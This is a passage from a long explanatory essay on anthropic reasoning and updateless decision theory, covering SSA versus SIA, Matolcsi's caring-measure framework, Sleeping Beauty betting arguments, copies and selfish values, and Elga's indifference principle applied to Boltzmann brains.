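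If eleven people play one round and exactly one of them is turned into 100 people, then 100 of the 110 people alive afterwards remember being copied and lean towards SIA. But ten of the eleven original players each have a single descendant, who leans towards SSA. As a participant in the discussion put it, most agents end up believing SIA, while most descendants of most of the original agents end up believing SSA. Someone who knew the whole tree of copies would find nothing in it that favours either group.

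Another commenter doubted that the result was specific to SSA and SIA, because an agent that weights its copies suitably can bet as if it followed almost any learning rule, including irrational ones. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times, tails creates copies, and the copies learn each result. Under ordinary updating, today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might have tomorrow. But an agent can value money its copies receive when the results so far are heads, tails, heads, and place no value on money they receive after the next toss, whatever its result. It will then bet like someone who is confident now and certain to lose that confidence tomorrow.

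Slepnev's agent seems to learn sensibly because he gave it a sensible mixture to start with. The construction yields 0.90 for how strongly someone with a given record should bet on being copied next. But this number comes from the agent's values, so an agent with a different mixture would get a different number from the same record.

### Many ways of caring at once

Matolcsi accepts this dependence on values and builds a general theory on it in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). In his view, taking an umbrella helps the versions of oneself in worlds where it rains and inconveniences the others, and whom to help more is a personal judgement. He calls his framework OSAC, for "optimization with subjective allocation of care".

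An agent in this framework uses a collection of weightings of worlds rather than a single one, and each weighting gets a fixed share of the agent's concern. The value available under each weighting has an upper limit. Suppose that 2% of the agent's concern goes to filling all of space with joy, with later times counting for less. If space turns out to contain a hundred times as many stars as the agent had thought, that share stays at 2%. A possibility can't dominate the agent's decisions just because its reward would be enormous or infinite, so Pascal's wager, which recommends religious belief because the possible reward is infinite, has no force.

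Matolcsi cares much less about simple worlds than Garrabrant does. He gives them only about 0.1% of his concern and the rest to weightings he calls "mystical", such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds or the best ones. He still acts mostly as if he lived in a universe with simple laws. A commenter asked how observations could change anything if there are no probabilities to update. Matolcsi replied with the example of the policy "get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons, and otherwise don't". This policy works in worlds with and without dragons, and someone who has seen no dragons is following one branch of it.

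He puts rough numbers on this. A person in a simple-looking world directly affects the 0.1% of his concern that goes to simple worlds. That person could also affect the dramatic worlds, but only if some strange story is true, for example that a deity in a dramatic world recruits helpers from plain ones. Matolcsi gives stories of this kind a weight of 0.1%, and multiplies by 1/4 because they are contrived. The mystical part is then

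0.999 × 0.001 × 1/4 ≈ 0.00025

compared with 0.001 for the direct part, which makes it about 20% of the total. He lowers this to 10% because he seems to live at an unusually important time in a simple world, and to 1% because he has little idea what such a deity would want. He describes the figures as made up but the conclusion as roughly right.

#### Two tests of the framework

One test is a variant of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Two theories seem equally plausible, and under both there are a million real worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. Under Theory A, all of these worlds can support life, while under Theory B only one can, and the theory doesn't specify which. Under SIA, B has a probability of about one in a million, which Matolcsi finds far too low.

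In the simplest version of his answer, he considers three weightings of inhabited worlds. One covers inhabited worlds under both theories and has a weight of 0.5. The other two cover inhabited worlds under A alone and under B alone, with weights of 0.05 each. Nearly all the inhabited worlds in the first weighting belong to A, so B's share of his influence is

0.05 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 8.3%

Suppose instead that B had specified 343,551 as the only constant that allows life, and scientists then measured that value. SIA gives each theory 50%, because each contains one inhabited world with this constant. Matolcsi would bet on B as if it were almost certain, because people who measure 343,551 have only a millionth of the influence in the weightings that A dominates, but all of it in the weighting reserved for B.

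The second test concerns survival. Around 2008, technical faults delayed the start of the Large Hadron Collider, and some people wondered whether the machine would have destroyed the world in every branch where it worked. Suppose a fault occurs in one branch out of a hundred. Then 1% of survivors see a fault if the machine is safe, and all of them do if it is deadly, so seeing a fault looks like 100 to 1 evidence that the machine is deadly.

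Matolcsi disagrees because most of the surviving futures in a world with deadly colliders belong to people who worked out the danger and never built one. The branch with the fault therefore has about 1% of the weight under either theory, so one fault is hardly any evidence. He would change his mind only after a run of faults with a probability of about one in a billion. By then, most of his remaining influence would be under a weighting that covers only worlds where people build a deadly machine, and he cares very little about that weighting.

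That last step shows how much freedom the framework allows. The answer depends on which groups of worlds get their own weighting, and Matolcsi decides this by what seems natural to him. He worries that he can invent weights for each puzzle until he gets the answer he wanted. In the framework's favour, he reports that he had no answer to some of his examples before he started. He would like to know whether other people who use the framework reach the same conclusions.

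### Adding everything up

A 2026 post whose title begins with *PSA* objects to both an objective measure and a caring measure. It argues that an objective measure based on simplicity makes people count for more if they are easier to find, and that a caring measure seems unmotivated because probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on someone's preferences. The post proposes using no measure. Instead, it would count every occurrence of each possible next input across all possible realities and divide each count by the total, which would directly give credences about the next observation.

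The difficulty is that everything occurs infinitely many times. In the usual way of counting infinite collections, infinity plus one is still infinity, and dividing one infinity by another gives no definite answer. The post draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's work with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If H is such a number, H + 1 is larger than H, and H divided by 2H is 1/2.

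Suppose, in a version of the two-colour example, that worlds like A and worlds like B each occur H times. Red then follows X in H places and blue follows X in 9H, so the credence in red is H/(10H) = 0.1. If worlds like A occur nine times as often as worlds like B, red and blue each follow X in 9H places, so the credence in red is 0.5. The method counts instances, as SIA does, and replaces world weights with the number of times each world occurs.

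The result depends on the order in which one adds. If an infinite collection of occurrences is listed as red, blue, red, blue and so on, about half of the first H are red. If the same occurrences are listed as red, red, blue, red, red, blue and so on, about two thirds are. Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, notes a similar problem with adding up value over infinite space, where the total depends on the starting point, and finds starting from the observer unprincipled. The *PSA* post suggests that the only principled order may come from a universal machine, as in UDASSA, which would bring back a preference for simplicity and perhaps some of its problems. The post also accepts that its proposal, unlike UDASSA, doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains.

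A commenter objected that counting fails even for a biased coin, because a quantum device can produce two results with any pair of probabilities, but there are still only two results to count. The author replied that a quantum multiverse is a single mathematical structure, and that within it one would integrate over the quantum weights instead of counting branches. The commenter found this less satisfying than the universal distribution, which lets an agent learn the right probabilities from observations without treating universes and their contents separately. When asked what the probabilities are in that case, the author described them as partly reality fluid and partly caring, and said that betting odds in cases like Sleeping Beauty still come from the agent's preferences.

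## What an agent can and cannot do without expectations about its experience

UDT lets an agent choose without a credence about what it will observe next, but people also use such credences for other things. They describe what they want in terms of what they expect to experience, and they prepare first for whatever seems most likely to happen to them. If an updateless agent can do these things in some other way, it may lose little by not having the credence.

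### Torture in an hour

In a comment under *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Dai gave an example of the difficulty with preferences. Someone faces torture in an hour. Before then, they can make copies of themselves who won't be tortured. Should they make as many copies as they can to lower their expectation of being tortured?

A person who faces an hour of torture might first make copies of themselves who won't be tortured. Under the counting rule, which divides credence equally among the resulting people, making nine copies reduces the person's credence in experiencing the torture from 1 to 1/10, and making 99 reduces it to 1/100. An updateless agent can't treat this reduction as a reason to make copies, because it compares whole histories. Making nine copies leaves the hour of suffering in the history and adds nine people who have an ordinary hour. The agent needs to know how much better or worse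 this addition makes the history, and a wish not to experience torture doesn't determine this.

Suppose the torture has a value of −100 and an ordinary hour a value of 1. The person has time either to make nine copies or to bribe the torturer, which would make the torture half as bad.

| What the person values | Nine copies | Bribe | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over their successors | −9.1 | −50 | Copies |
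| The total over their successors | −91 | −50 | Bribe |
| The experience of the original body | −100 | −50 | Bribe |

The average matches the counting rule's result, since 1/10 × (−100) + 9/10 × 1 is also −9.1. Someone who adds up the values would prefer copying only if they could make more than fifty copies, and then only because of the extra pleasant hours. UDT gives the right choice for each row of the table but no reason to pick one row over another. In ordinary life nobody has to pick, because all three rows give the same answer for a person with only one successor.

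In the comments on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, Slepnev complained that he had always thought of his preferences as being about his own future, such as a high chance of chocolate, but UDT required him to decide whether he was better or worse off if an extra copy of him existed and got a slightly inferior piece. He found it ironic that Dai had invented the theory to understand such problems, when it mostly hid them. Dai replied that he had pointed this out in an earlier post. He agreed that people's intuitions about copies contradict one another, but thought they might still be a place to start.

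Armstrong had a clear intuition in at least one case. If he were one of two identical copies and one of them was about to die, he would give up a chocolate now so that the survivor could have two, but he wouldn't do this for a stranger. A participant in the 2009 discussion was also confident that selfishness doesn't require anticipation. A selfish person cares about a particular bundle of memories and personality traits, and can restate this as a preference about the history of the universe. The restatement works well for distinguishing oneself from a stranger, but in the torture case all ten people have the same bundle, so it doesn't settle whether to add up their experiences or average them.

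### Preferences that change after copying

In 2011, Armstrong tried to work out what his intuitions implied for Yudkowsky's lottery. In his version, the ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and a winner again becomes a trillion copies, who later merge. He measured utility in chocolate bars.

Before the draw, he cared about the average welfare of his future copies. Giving up one bar now so that the merged winner could have two was therefore worth

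−1 + 2/1,000,000

and he refused. By this test, he didn't expect to end up having won.

After the copies were made but before any of them knew the result, he felt intuitively that each should use SIA and care only about himself. A trillion winners with a weight of one in a million outweigh one loser by a million to one. If someone offered each person two bars on winning in exchange for one bar now, he would accept and expect to gain almost a full bar. But before the draw, the same offer looked terrible, because he would almost certainly lose and his only successor would then give up a bar for nothing. He would have paid to stop anyone from offering his copies the trade.

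Someone could profit from this by charging him first to withhold the offer and then to restore it. Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were badly wrong, although he had started from a seemingly respectable utility function. He could be exploited because he had used two utility functions. An updateless agent that averages would refuse the offer both before and after copying, and one that adds up the winners' gains would accept it both times. Both agents are consistent because they evaluate their later reply with the utility function they had at the start.

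One commenter thought Armstrong had confused anticipation with probability. On this view, anticipation is a loose heuristic that changes with what a person observes, while the probabilities that should guide a decision stay fixed. Someone halfway through the procedure can anticipate having won and still see that acting on this feeling would be a mistake.

The conflict is not peculiar to lotteries. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai looked for a way to build an agent that cares about itself more than others, and found three:

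- Its utility can depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the rewards it perceives.
- It can have a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the individual it is to favour. UDT allows this.
- It can start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

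Dai argued that agents of the first and third kinds, which both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, would want to change themselves. He also gave an example without a predictor, in which an egoist is about to be copied into two people. One of them will then choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that whoever gets the choice will choose the two units for the other. Afterwards, an egoist who cares about his own perceptions takes the one unit for himself. The earlier self would therefore rather become a different kind of agent before the copying.

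An agent of the second kind doesn't have this problem, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Nesov replied that a pointer could replace the description. A number stored in a computer can refer to a position in a file on the same machine, and it still refers to the same data if someone moves the whole computer. In the same way, a person's values could refer to whoever has them. Copying causes a problem, however, because duplicating the computer produces two pointers, each referring to the data on its own machine. Likewise, each copy of the egoist will favour himself.

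People could avoid further changes by fixing their present selfish values in place. Dai pointed out that they might instead regard the earlier changes as mistakes and reverse them. Someone who had become selfish in the third way and reversed every change would no longer be selfish. Dai didn't know which course was right. UDT doesn't settle the question either, because it allows a person to value some copies more than others, as long as these values never change in response to what they observe.

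### Asking what evolution would favour

In his comment about the torture case, Dai suggested that when a preference is incoherent, or when it is unclear how to translate it into UDT's terms, one could choose the translation that would lead to the most evolutionary success. Another participant had already proposed this approach.

The other participant had applied this to the lottery. Splitting and merging would give an organism no information about the draw, so if it often split, merged and bet on whether it had won, evolution would lead it to price those bets at the ordinary odds. Similarly, creatures that evolved among teleporters, which dismantle a body and rebuild it elsewhere, would step into them without fear.

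But Dai saw that the answer depends on where one looks. In some possible worlds, the winning lottery numbers have always been digits of pi, and someone who sampled mainly from those worlds would find that successful agents expected more digits of pi. To avoid this, one needs a measure under which most of reality resembles our part of it, and Dai thought that algorithmic complexity might provide one. A commenter asked why evolving simple agents in a grid on his own computer seemed to give a definite answer, and whether he was building "where to look" into the grid. He was building it in by choosing the rules of the only world in which those agents competed.

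One also has to define success. Dai preferred to count how much of reality an agent influences, rather than how many copies or descendants it has. If descendants count, the person in the torture case should make copies whether or not anyone is going to torture them. If influence counts, the torture matters only because it might leave the victim less able to achieve things later. Neither standard accounts for how much the torture hurts, so neither faithfully translates what the person wanted.

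### Deciding what to plan for first

An ideal updateless agent works out a reply to every input it might receive. A real agent doesn't have time to do this, and it seems to need expectations about its future inputs to decide which replies to work out first.

One participant in the 2009 discussion said that an AI that didn't know what was likely to happen might study the implications of the Loch Ness monster's being real while an asteroid was heading for the Earth. Another answered that Dai shouldn't worry about efficiency yet, because one has to know the ideal calculation before looking for a fast approximation to it.

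The objector replied that a fast approximation wouldn't help. If a UDT agent chooses without anticipating its experience, it must aim to do well on average over everything it is prepared for, however improbable. It would then do worse against asteroids than a program designed only to stop them, even with unlimited computing time.

This second argument is mistaken. Seeing an asteroid and seeing a monster are different inputs, so a policy can include the best response to each. An updateless agent sometimes accepts a loss in one world for a gain in another, but only when no single policy does best in both, and it compares the loss and the gain according to the weight it gives each world. It doesn't need to give monsters as much weight as asteroids.

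The first argument still holds for an agent with limited time, which can't work on both replies at once. It could wait for an input and then work out only its reply to that input, as in the first version of UDT, but by the time it sees the asteroid, it may be too late to start designing a rocket.

#### Anticipation as a measure of control

Nesov proposed a definition of anticipation that would help with this, in the comments on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*. For any input I, it is the total measure of the possible worlds that the agent expects it could control after receiving I:

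C(I) = Σ weight(w)

The sum runs over every world w that the agent's reply to I can affect. An agent can use this number to decide how much time to spend planning for each input and how to coordinate its replies. Nesov offered it tentatively, saying no one knew what anticipation meant in UDT. Slepnev tentatively agreed but wanted to understand it better.

In the two-colour example, suppose that what the agent does after each light matters only in the world where it sees that light. A reply to red then affects only world A, so C(red) is 0.9. A reply to blue affects only world B, so C(blue) is 0.1. The nine instances in B don't increase this figure, because they all belong to the same world. The results equal the credences from counting by worlds, but small changes to the example show that they aren't probabilities:

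| Version of the example | C(red) | C(green) | C(blue) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| In A, one copy sees red and another sees green | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| In B, a predictor rewards or punishes the agent's reply to red | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Nothing the agent does after seeing blue makes any difference | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the second version, the agent has reason to prepare fully for both red and green, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 0.9. In the third, a reply to red matters even in the world where nobody sees red. In the last, the agent has no reason to prepare for blue, though it would be strange to say it should be sure it won't see blue. Nesov's quantity measures where the agent's decisions matter, which can differ from where the agent might find itself.

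Planning also depends on the stakes. If thinking carefully about red would improve the outcome in A by 1, and thinking carefully about blue would improve the outcome in B by 20, the expected benefits are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2. The agent should think about blue first, despite its lower measure. This problem isn't specific to Nesov's definition, since an ordinary planner with probabilities also has to consider the stakes. But here the stakes may depend on how the agent values its copies. If thinking about either colour would improve each instance's outcome by 1, an agent that adds up the nine benefits in B gets 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, the same as for red, and gives the two colours equal priority. An agent that averages the benefits puts red first.

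The definition also requires a separate weight for each world. Slepnev pointed out that someone might care about the total amount of chocolate in two worlds, which works like weighting them equally, or about the product of the two amounts. With the product, the value of chocolate in one world depends on how much there is in the other, so the agent has no fixed weights to add up.

Another exchange on LessWrong suggests why this kind of control and ordinary anticipation usually coincide. One commenter argued that people anticipate the part of the "game" that they value and can plan for, and ignore possibilities in which things go crazy. Another objected that physics provides a measure over a person's successors. This commenter argued that agents whose anticipation matches the measure make better decisions by that measure, so most evolved beings, also by that measure, will have matching anticipation.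 Both accounts explain why anticipation works well for creatures that nobody copies, but they don't give much reason to trust it once copying begins.

#### Estimates that come before the plan

UDT1.01, a later variant of the theory, addresses the related difficulty that choosing a policy already requires information about the world. It distinguishes plannable observations, which an agent can decide how to respond to beforehand, from unplanned ones, where it can't or hasn't. Seeing rain is plannable. But to compare policies, the agent first needs estimates of such things as the chance of rain if it steps outside, or how its conduct in wartime would affect the chance of war. It may have to think for a long time to get these estimates. They affect its choice just as observations do, but it had no plan for reacting to them.

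The agent could extend its policy to cover the results of its own thinking. That would make the policy much larger, and comparing such policies would require more estimates, which the agent hadn't planned for either. Even a policy that covers only outside observations quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no observations can come out in 1,024 ways. With two possible actions for each outcome, there are 2^1,024 policies, or about 10^308. If the world can react to the whole policy, a full description of the world may have to cover all of these policies.

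The developer therefore thinks agents will have to "update towards a good way to be updateless". They would learn what kind of world they are in, then use this to make plans that still account for other branches. At minimum, an agent with such estimates should never do worse than if it had ignored them and committed in advance to an action that depends only on plannable observations.

After each sequence of observations, a UDT1.01 agent has new estimates, including those of expected utilities, its own policy, and how its actions affect the probabilities of later observations. This updateless agent therefore has something like credences about its next observation, and it uses them to choose. However, the model has a single stream of observations and no copies, so the agent never has to choose between 0.9 and 0.5 in a case like the two-colour example. The theory is also unfinished. Its proof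 of optimality relies on assumptions that its developer considers worryingly strong, and the theory ran into problems when combined with a logical inductor, an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements.

### Keeping the feeling

Even if people could plan and choose without anticipation, they might not want to lose it. One participant in the 2009 discussion said that exchanging his thread of subjective experience for something else would be much the same as death. He would consider it only to escape something like a googol (10^100) years of torture. Dai conceded that he probably wouldn't want to give his up either. But he expected to start making crazy decisions once copying and merging became possible, unless he switched to UDT or someone found a better solution.

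He proposed two compromises. One was to decide by UDT and leave the feeling of anticipation to a separate computation. The other was for a person to make a copy of themselves that switches to UDT before it starts running. The person gives this copy most of their resources and goes on living a single life under its protection.

The separate computation would need a rule for how much to anticipate each outcome, and this rule could conflict with the agent's choices. Someone who had made nine copies might feel only a tenth of their earlier dread, even if their considered values favoured bribing the torturer. Dread is also unpleasant, so if the computation never affects a decision, an agent that cares about its feelings has good reason to choose the rule that produces the least dread and the most hope. The result might feel just like anticipation, but it would no longer respond to what was going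 to happen.

In October 2009, Dai compared keeping anticipation to keeping religious faith. He imagined a friend who thinks faith is irrational but keeps it for comfort, trusting other people to prevent any serious mistakes. Dai had similar thoughts about anticipation, though he said nobody yet knew for sure that it was irrational. He asked whether anyone would give it up on purely intellectual grounds. One respondent said that people don't decide this, because if anticipation is nonsense, anyone who understood why would already have lost it. The respondent added that they would rather know the truth. This reply assumes that anticipation depends on a belief, but Dai had described it as a subroutine of the human decision process that also produces experiences people value for their own sake. Those experiences might survive the discovery that anticipation is nonsense, as a fear of heights can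 survive the knowledge that a balcony is safe.

### Acting on old weights in one actual world

Tyrrell McAllister asked in 2010 what an updateless agent could be thinking when it hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging. It is easy to see why someone would build such an agent. Before the toss, the builder expects to gain from its willingness to pay, and the builder's probabilities at that time become the agent's fixed weights. The agent's own point of view, once the coin has landed, is harder to imagine. McAllister described three possibilities:

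1. All the possible worlds are equally real to the agent, and it acts in all of them at once. McAllister believed that this was roughly Dai's view.
2. Only one world is actual, but the agent still cares about the others. It is glad that Omega paid $10,000 in a world that might have been.
3. Only one world is actual, and the agent cares about nothing else. In that world, it wants only to do the right thing, which means choosing the act that scores highest by the function its builder gave it.

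McAllister developed the third view, on which the agent is a deontologist, judging acts by whether they are right and not by their results. The weights in its function are part of its definition of "right" and no longer express what it believes. It can accept that the world where Omega would have paid the $10,000 is now impossible and still hand over the $100, because the function that defines its duty includes that world. By its own standard it has lost nothing, since it wanted only to do the right thing. McAllister inferred that Omega could never truly mug such an agent, because Omega would have to ask for some of the agent's utility instead of $100, and the agent gets all the utility it can hope for by acting rightly.

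This was an interpretation of UDT, not a change to it. After criticism from Nesov, McAllister limited it to cases where each world has its own probability and utility function. It separates the agent's belief about which world is actual from the weights it uses to evaluate acts, which are easy to confuse in the two-colour example. After seeing blue, the agent can be certain that the actual world is B and still multiply U(A) by 0.9 when it evaluates an act. Before the light comes on, however, it has to decide whether its credence in red should be 0.9 or 0.5, and it should act the same way in either case.

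A critic objected that beliefs should serve a purpose and not "fly in the ether". McAllister, citing Yudkowsky's original advice, replied that a belief about which world is actual serves its purpose by shaping what one anticipates. The critic thought this applied to people, but that the idea of anticipated experience generally makes no sense for a formally described agent.

The deontological reading suits a machine better than a person. Someone facing torture wants a certain kind of experience more than they want to have acted rightly, and knowing they chose the best policy would be little comfort. UDT can take that preference into account only if somebody includes it in the function that defines the right act.

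In 2009, Nesov told Yudkowsky that the world should use UDT and people should not, thereby assigning the two roles to different parties. Asked to explain, he said that people would run on the AI as a kind of substrate and consist of its decisions, but that humanity "is not about optimization". Dai's protective copy divides the roles in the same way on a smaller scale.

The torture case is a problem for the protector too. If someone under its care faces torture it can't prevent, the protector must decide whether making nine copies of that person would help them. Nesov said that the connection between past and future persons is something the AI "puts into place in the right way", but UDT doesn't specify which way is right.

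## The case for keeping ordinary updated credences

An agent that chooses by policy can still update its beliefs by the self-indication assumption (SIA), the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or any other rule, since this won't affect what it does. The 2024 LessWrong post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes this agent from one that updates and then picks the action that looks best by its revised credences. Either agent can use evidential decision theory (the EDT of the title).

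Defenders of updating want to preserve a belief that evidence can support or undermine, whatever the agent does with it. Dai's proposal to compute anticipation separately from choice was meant to preserve a feeling. In an example adapted from Paul Christiano, you have no idea whether a mathematical statement is true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time displays "true". You should now be 99% confident. But if a hundred copies of you each have a calculator, and exactly one calculator is wrong, at least one copy sees "true" whether or not the statement is true. An agent that rules out only worlds where no copy has its input therefore stays at 50%. If a teacher is about to announce the answer, this agent will be no more confident of hearing "true" than "false".

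The same agent can still bet sensibly if it chooses by policy, though its belief remains strange. Betting on "true" after seeing "true" wins for 99 copies if the statement is true and loses for one copy if it is false, so the agent accepts odds of up to 99 to 1.

### Counting the second awakening twice

Agents that act on their updated beliefs can make bad bets. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes (once after heads, twice after tails), someone offers her a bet that loses $3 if the coin landed heads and wins $1 if it landed tails. On Sunday, a policy of accepting is worth

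1/2 × (−3) + 1/2 × 2 × 1 = −0.5

so she should plan to refuse. But when she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she is also an evidential reasoner, she takes her own acceptance as a sign that she accepts at every awakening, so she expects to win $2 after tails. Accepting now seems to be worth

1/3 × (−3) + 2/3 × 2 = +1/3

and she accepts. A causal reasoner treats the bet at the other awakening as outside her control and counts only the $1 from this one. The four combinations value the bet as follows, if SSA's reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings:

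| Decision theory | Rule for updating | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | SIA | +1/3 | Accept |
| Causal | SIA | −1/3 | Refuse |
| Evidential | SSA | −1/2 | Refuse |
| Causal | SSA | −1 | Refuse |

The evidential reasoner with SIA counts the second awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the payoff. The causal reasoner with SSA doesn't count it at all. That reasoner would also refuse a bet that lost only $1.50 on heads, although a policy of accepting it is worth +$0.25. The other two combinations count the second awakening once and agree with the Sunday plan whatever the stakes. In the calculator example, counting twice leads an agent to accept odds of 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1.

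Briggs (2010), whose argument the post retells, showed how this mistake can lead to a certain loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. At each awakening, she is offered a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. By SIA and evidential reasoning, this bet is worth 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12 = 5/3, or about $1.67, so she takes it every time. She then loses $2 whether the coin lands heads (17 − 19) or tails (−14 + 6 + 6). The post credits Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) with a similar argument against evidential reasoners who use SSA with a wider reference class.

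### What the loss shows about belief

The post's author accepts the arithmetic but denies that it makes SIA unreasonable. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will bind herself to take only the first bet, since she has no awakening to update on yet. If she can't, she has to decide after waking, when she thinks tails is more likely. By her credences at that point, refusing the second bet would leave her with 1/3 × 17 + 2/3 × (−14) = −$3.67 on average. Accepting it limits her loss to a certain $2, so she has reason to accept even if she knows that taking both bets guarantees a loss. The author takes the same view of counterfactual mugging: an agent should commit to paying if it can do so beforehand, but needn't pay if it first encounters the problem after the coin has landed.

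Defenders of UDT can reply that we should judge a way of choosing by how well it does on average over the whole experiment. An agent's earlier and later selves normally share a purpose, and good advice shouldn't set them against each other. This reply is strong in Beauty's case, because she wants the same money on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and her later choices lose it. It is weaker against someone who cares only about what happens in the actual world. For that person, the coin toss helps determine which outcomes matter, so refusing to pay Omega need not go against a purpose shared with an earlier self.

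This standard also requires a set of starting weights for judging the plan. Dai pointed out a related difficulty in the comments: someone might resolve to use today's credences as their fixed weights if they ever become updateless. Once updateless, they could argue that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about UDT, and use their credences from that age instead. The post's author saw no earlier mistake that needed correcting. Dai also found it odd that updating might be correct if almost all future agents will descend from agents that chose to stop updating. The author replied that those agents, unlike him, are bound by their predecessors' choices.

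Neither side of this exchange shows that Beauty should believe the coin is as likely to have landed heads as tails. Refusing the second bet is the better policy even if she wakes with a credence of 2/3 in tails. Inferring the belief from the bet requires assuming that a belief is reasonable only if acting on it leads to good results. The author rejects this assumption for three reasons.

One objection to choosing credences so that bets come out right is that it makes beliefs depend on the wrong things. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a causal reasoner gets the right answer with SIA and an evidential reasoner gets it with SSA, so they would need different credences about the same coin on the same evidence. Someone unsure which decision theory is correct would need a credence in between. The right credence would also depend on whether Beauty cares about her other awakenings. A commenter compared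 SIA and evidential reasoning to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one after. Each recipe works, but following both puts in too much red. The author replied that the comparison fails because SIA is a theory of what to believe and was never meant to make bets come out right.

Second, refusing to update doesn't guarantee good bets either. The post credits Conitzer (2017) with a case in which an agent's choices are linked even though its inputs differ in some irrelevant way. AlephNeil's calendar, which shows α on one day and β on the other, can illustrate this. After seeing α, an agent that only rules out worlds without its input eliminates the one world where α never appears, which leaves tails with a credence of 2/3. If it also expects to choose the same way on seeing β, it counts both tails bets and values the $3 bet at +1/3, just as an evidential reasoner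 with SIA does. UDT1.1 avoids this mistake by comparing whole policies.

In another of the post's examples, one of ten people receives a red jacket if a coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. Everyone in red is offered a bet, which can be set to win $5 on heads and lose $1 on tails. A selfish person who doesn't update on having a red jacket values the bet at 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = +$2. But before the jackets are handed out, planning to accept is worth 1/2 × 1/10 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = −$0.25 to each person. Someone who updates on the jacket gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses the bet.

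The third reason is that updating has a justification of its own. According to the author, the probability of a world after one observes X should be proportional to

P(world) × P(I exist, given that world) × share of its observers who observe X

Updating gives SSA if I was certain to exist in any world with observers, and SIA if I was more likely to exist in a world with more observers. The author finds both answers defensible, so the case for updating doesn't settle whether the credence in red in the two-colour example should be 0.9 or 0.5.

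### Equal credence for duplicates

The indifference principle that Jones and Müller applied to Freya's successors at least settles how to divide a single world's probability among its instances. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil learns someone has made a duplicate of him with the same memories and sensations. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be the duplicate as the original. In general, people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable should give equal credence to being each of them.

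A step in Elga's argument uses a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Experimenters put Al to sleep, duplicate him, toss the coin and wake both people. Suppose one of them learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga claims that his credence in heads should still be 10%. If a is his initial credence in being Al, this requires

0.1 × a / [0.1 × a + 0.9 × (1 − a)] = 0.1

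and the only solution is a = 1/2.

However, the claim about the coin already relies on the principle. If someone starts out 90% confident of being Al, the news raises his credence in heads to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 1/2. He can say that it should, since the news links heads to being Al. The argument will persuade only people who already feel that the news is irrelevant to the coin.

Elga's principle gives Dr. Evil a definite credence about what he will observe next. If he is about to look out of a window, he should assign probability 1/2 to seeing the moon. The principle doesn't settle the two-colour example, where the dispute is over the probabilities of A and B themselves.

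### Boltzmann brains and the next moment

If the universe is so large that almost everyone with your present experience is a Boltzmann brain, the principle implies that you should be almost certain you are one too. Most Boltzmann brains last only a moment, so you would have no reason to expect an ordinary next moment.

This conclusion also seems to undermine itself. A Boltzmann brain's memories are random, including its memories of the physics that predicts Boltzmann brains. But if you respond by trusting your memories, the physics leads you back to the same conclusion. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that this circle is an illusion, and explains why with a simpler example. Suppose you take a pill from a bottle you think contains aspirin, then read on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions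 on pill bottles.

What you should believe depends on how likely you were to see those words under each explanation, and you can settle on a stable belief in each of the following cases. If you had ruled out every explanation except that you took the drug, you should conclude that you took it, even though the drug makes labels untrustworthy. If many other strange explanations were equally likely to produce the same words, you should be confident that something is wrong but doubt that Labelscramble is the cause. If the drug makes people see a hundred random characters, a readable label is strong evidence that you didn't take it.

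Elga applies the same reasoning to Boltzmann brains. People who reject the indifference principle can believe, without circularity, that they are ordinary humans in a large universe. People who accept it must doubt that combination, but they can still think that they are humans in a small universe without Boltzmann brains, or Boltzmann brains in a large one.

Whether you are more likely to be a human in a small universe or a Boltzmann brain in a large one depends partly on how often random brains have experiences as orderly as yours. Suppose that the two universes are initially equally likely, and that one in 10^10 humans has your exact experience, compared with one in 10^30 Boltzmann brains. Under a rule like SSA, which Elga's model uses, your experience then favours being a human in the small universe by 10^20 to 1. But if the large universe contains 10^60 brains, 10^30 of them have your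 experience, and SIA would favour the large universe by about 10^30 to 1. An agent's confidence that the next moment will be ordinary can therefore depend on whether it accepts SSA or SIA.

In *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025) give a Bayesian argument that evidence for a vast number of Boltzmann duplicates is not evidence that you are one of them. But in a later draft with two other philosophers, they accept that two of their arguments against the indifference principle rest on questionable assumptions.

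### A bias against being deceived

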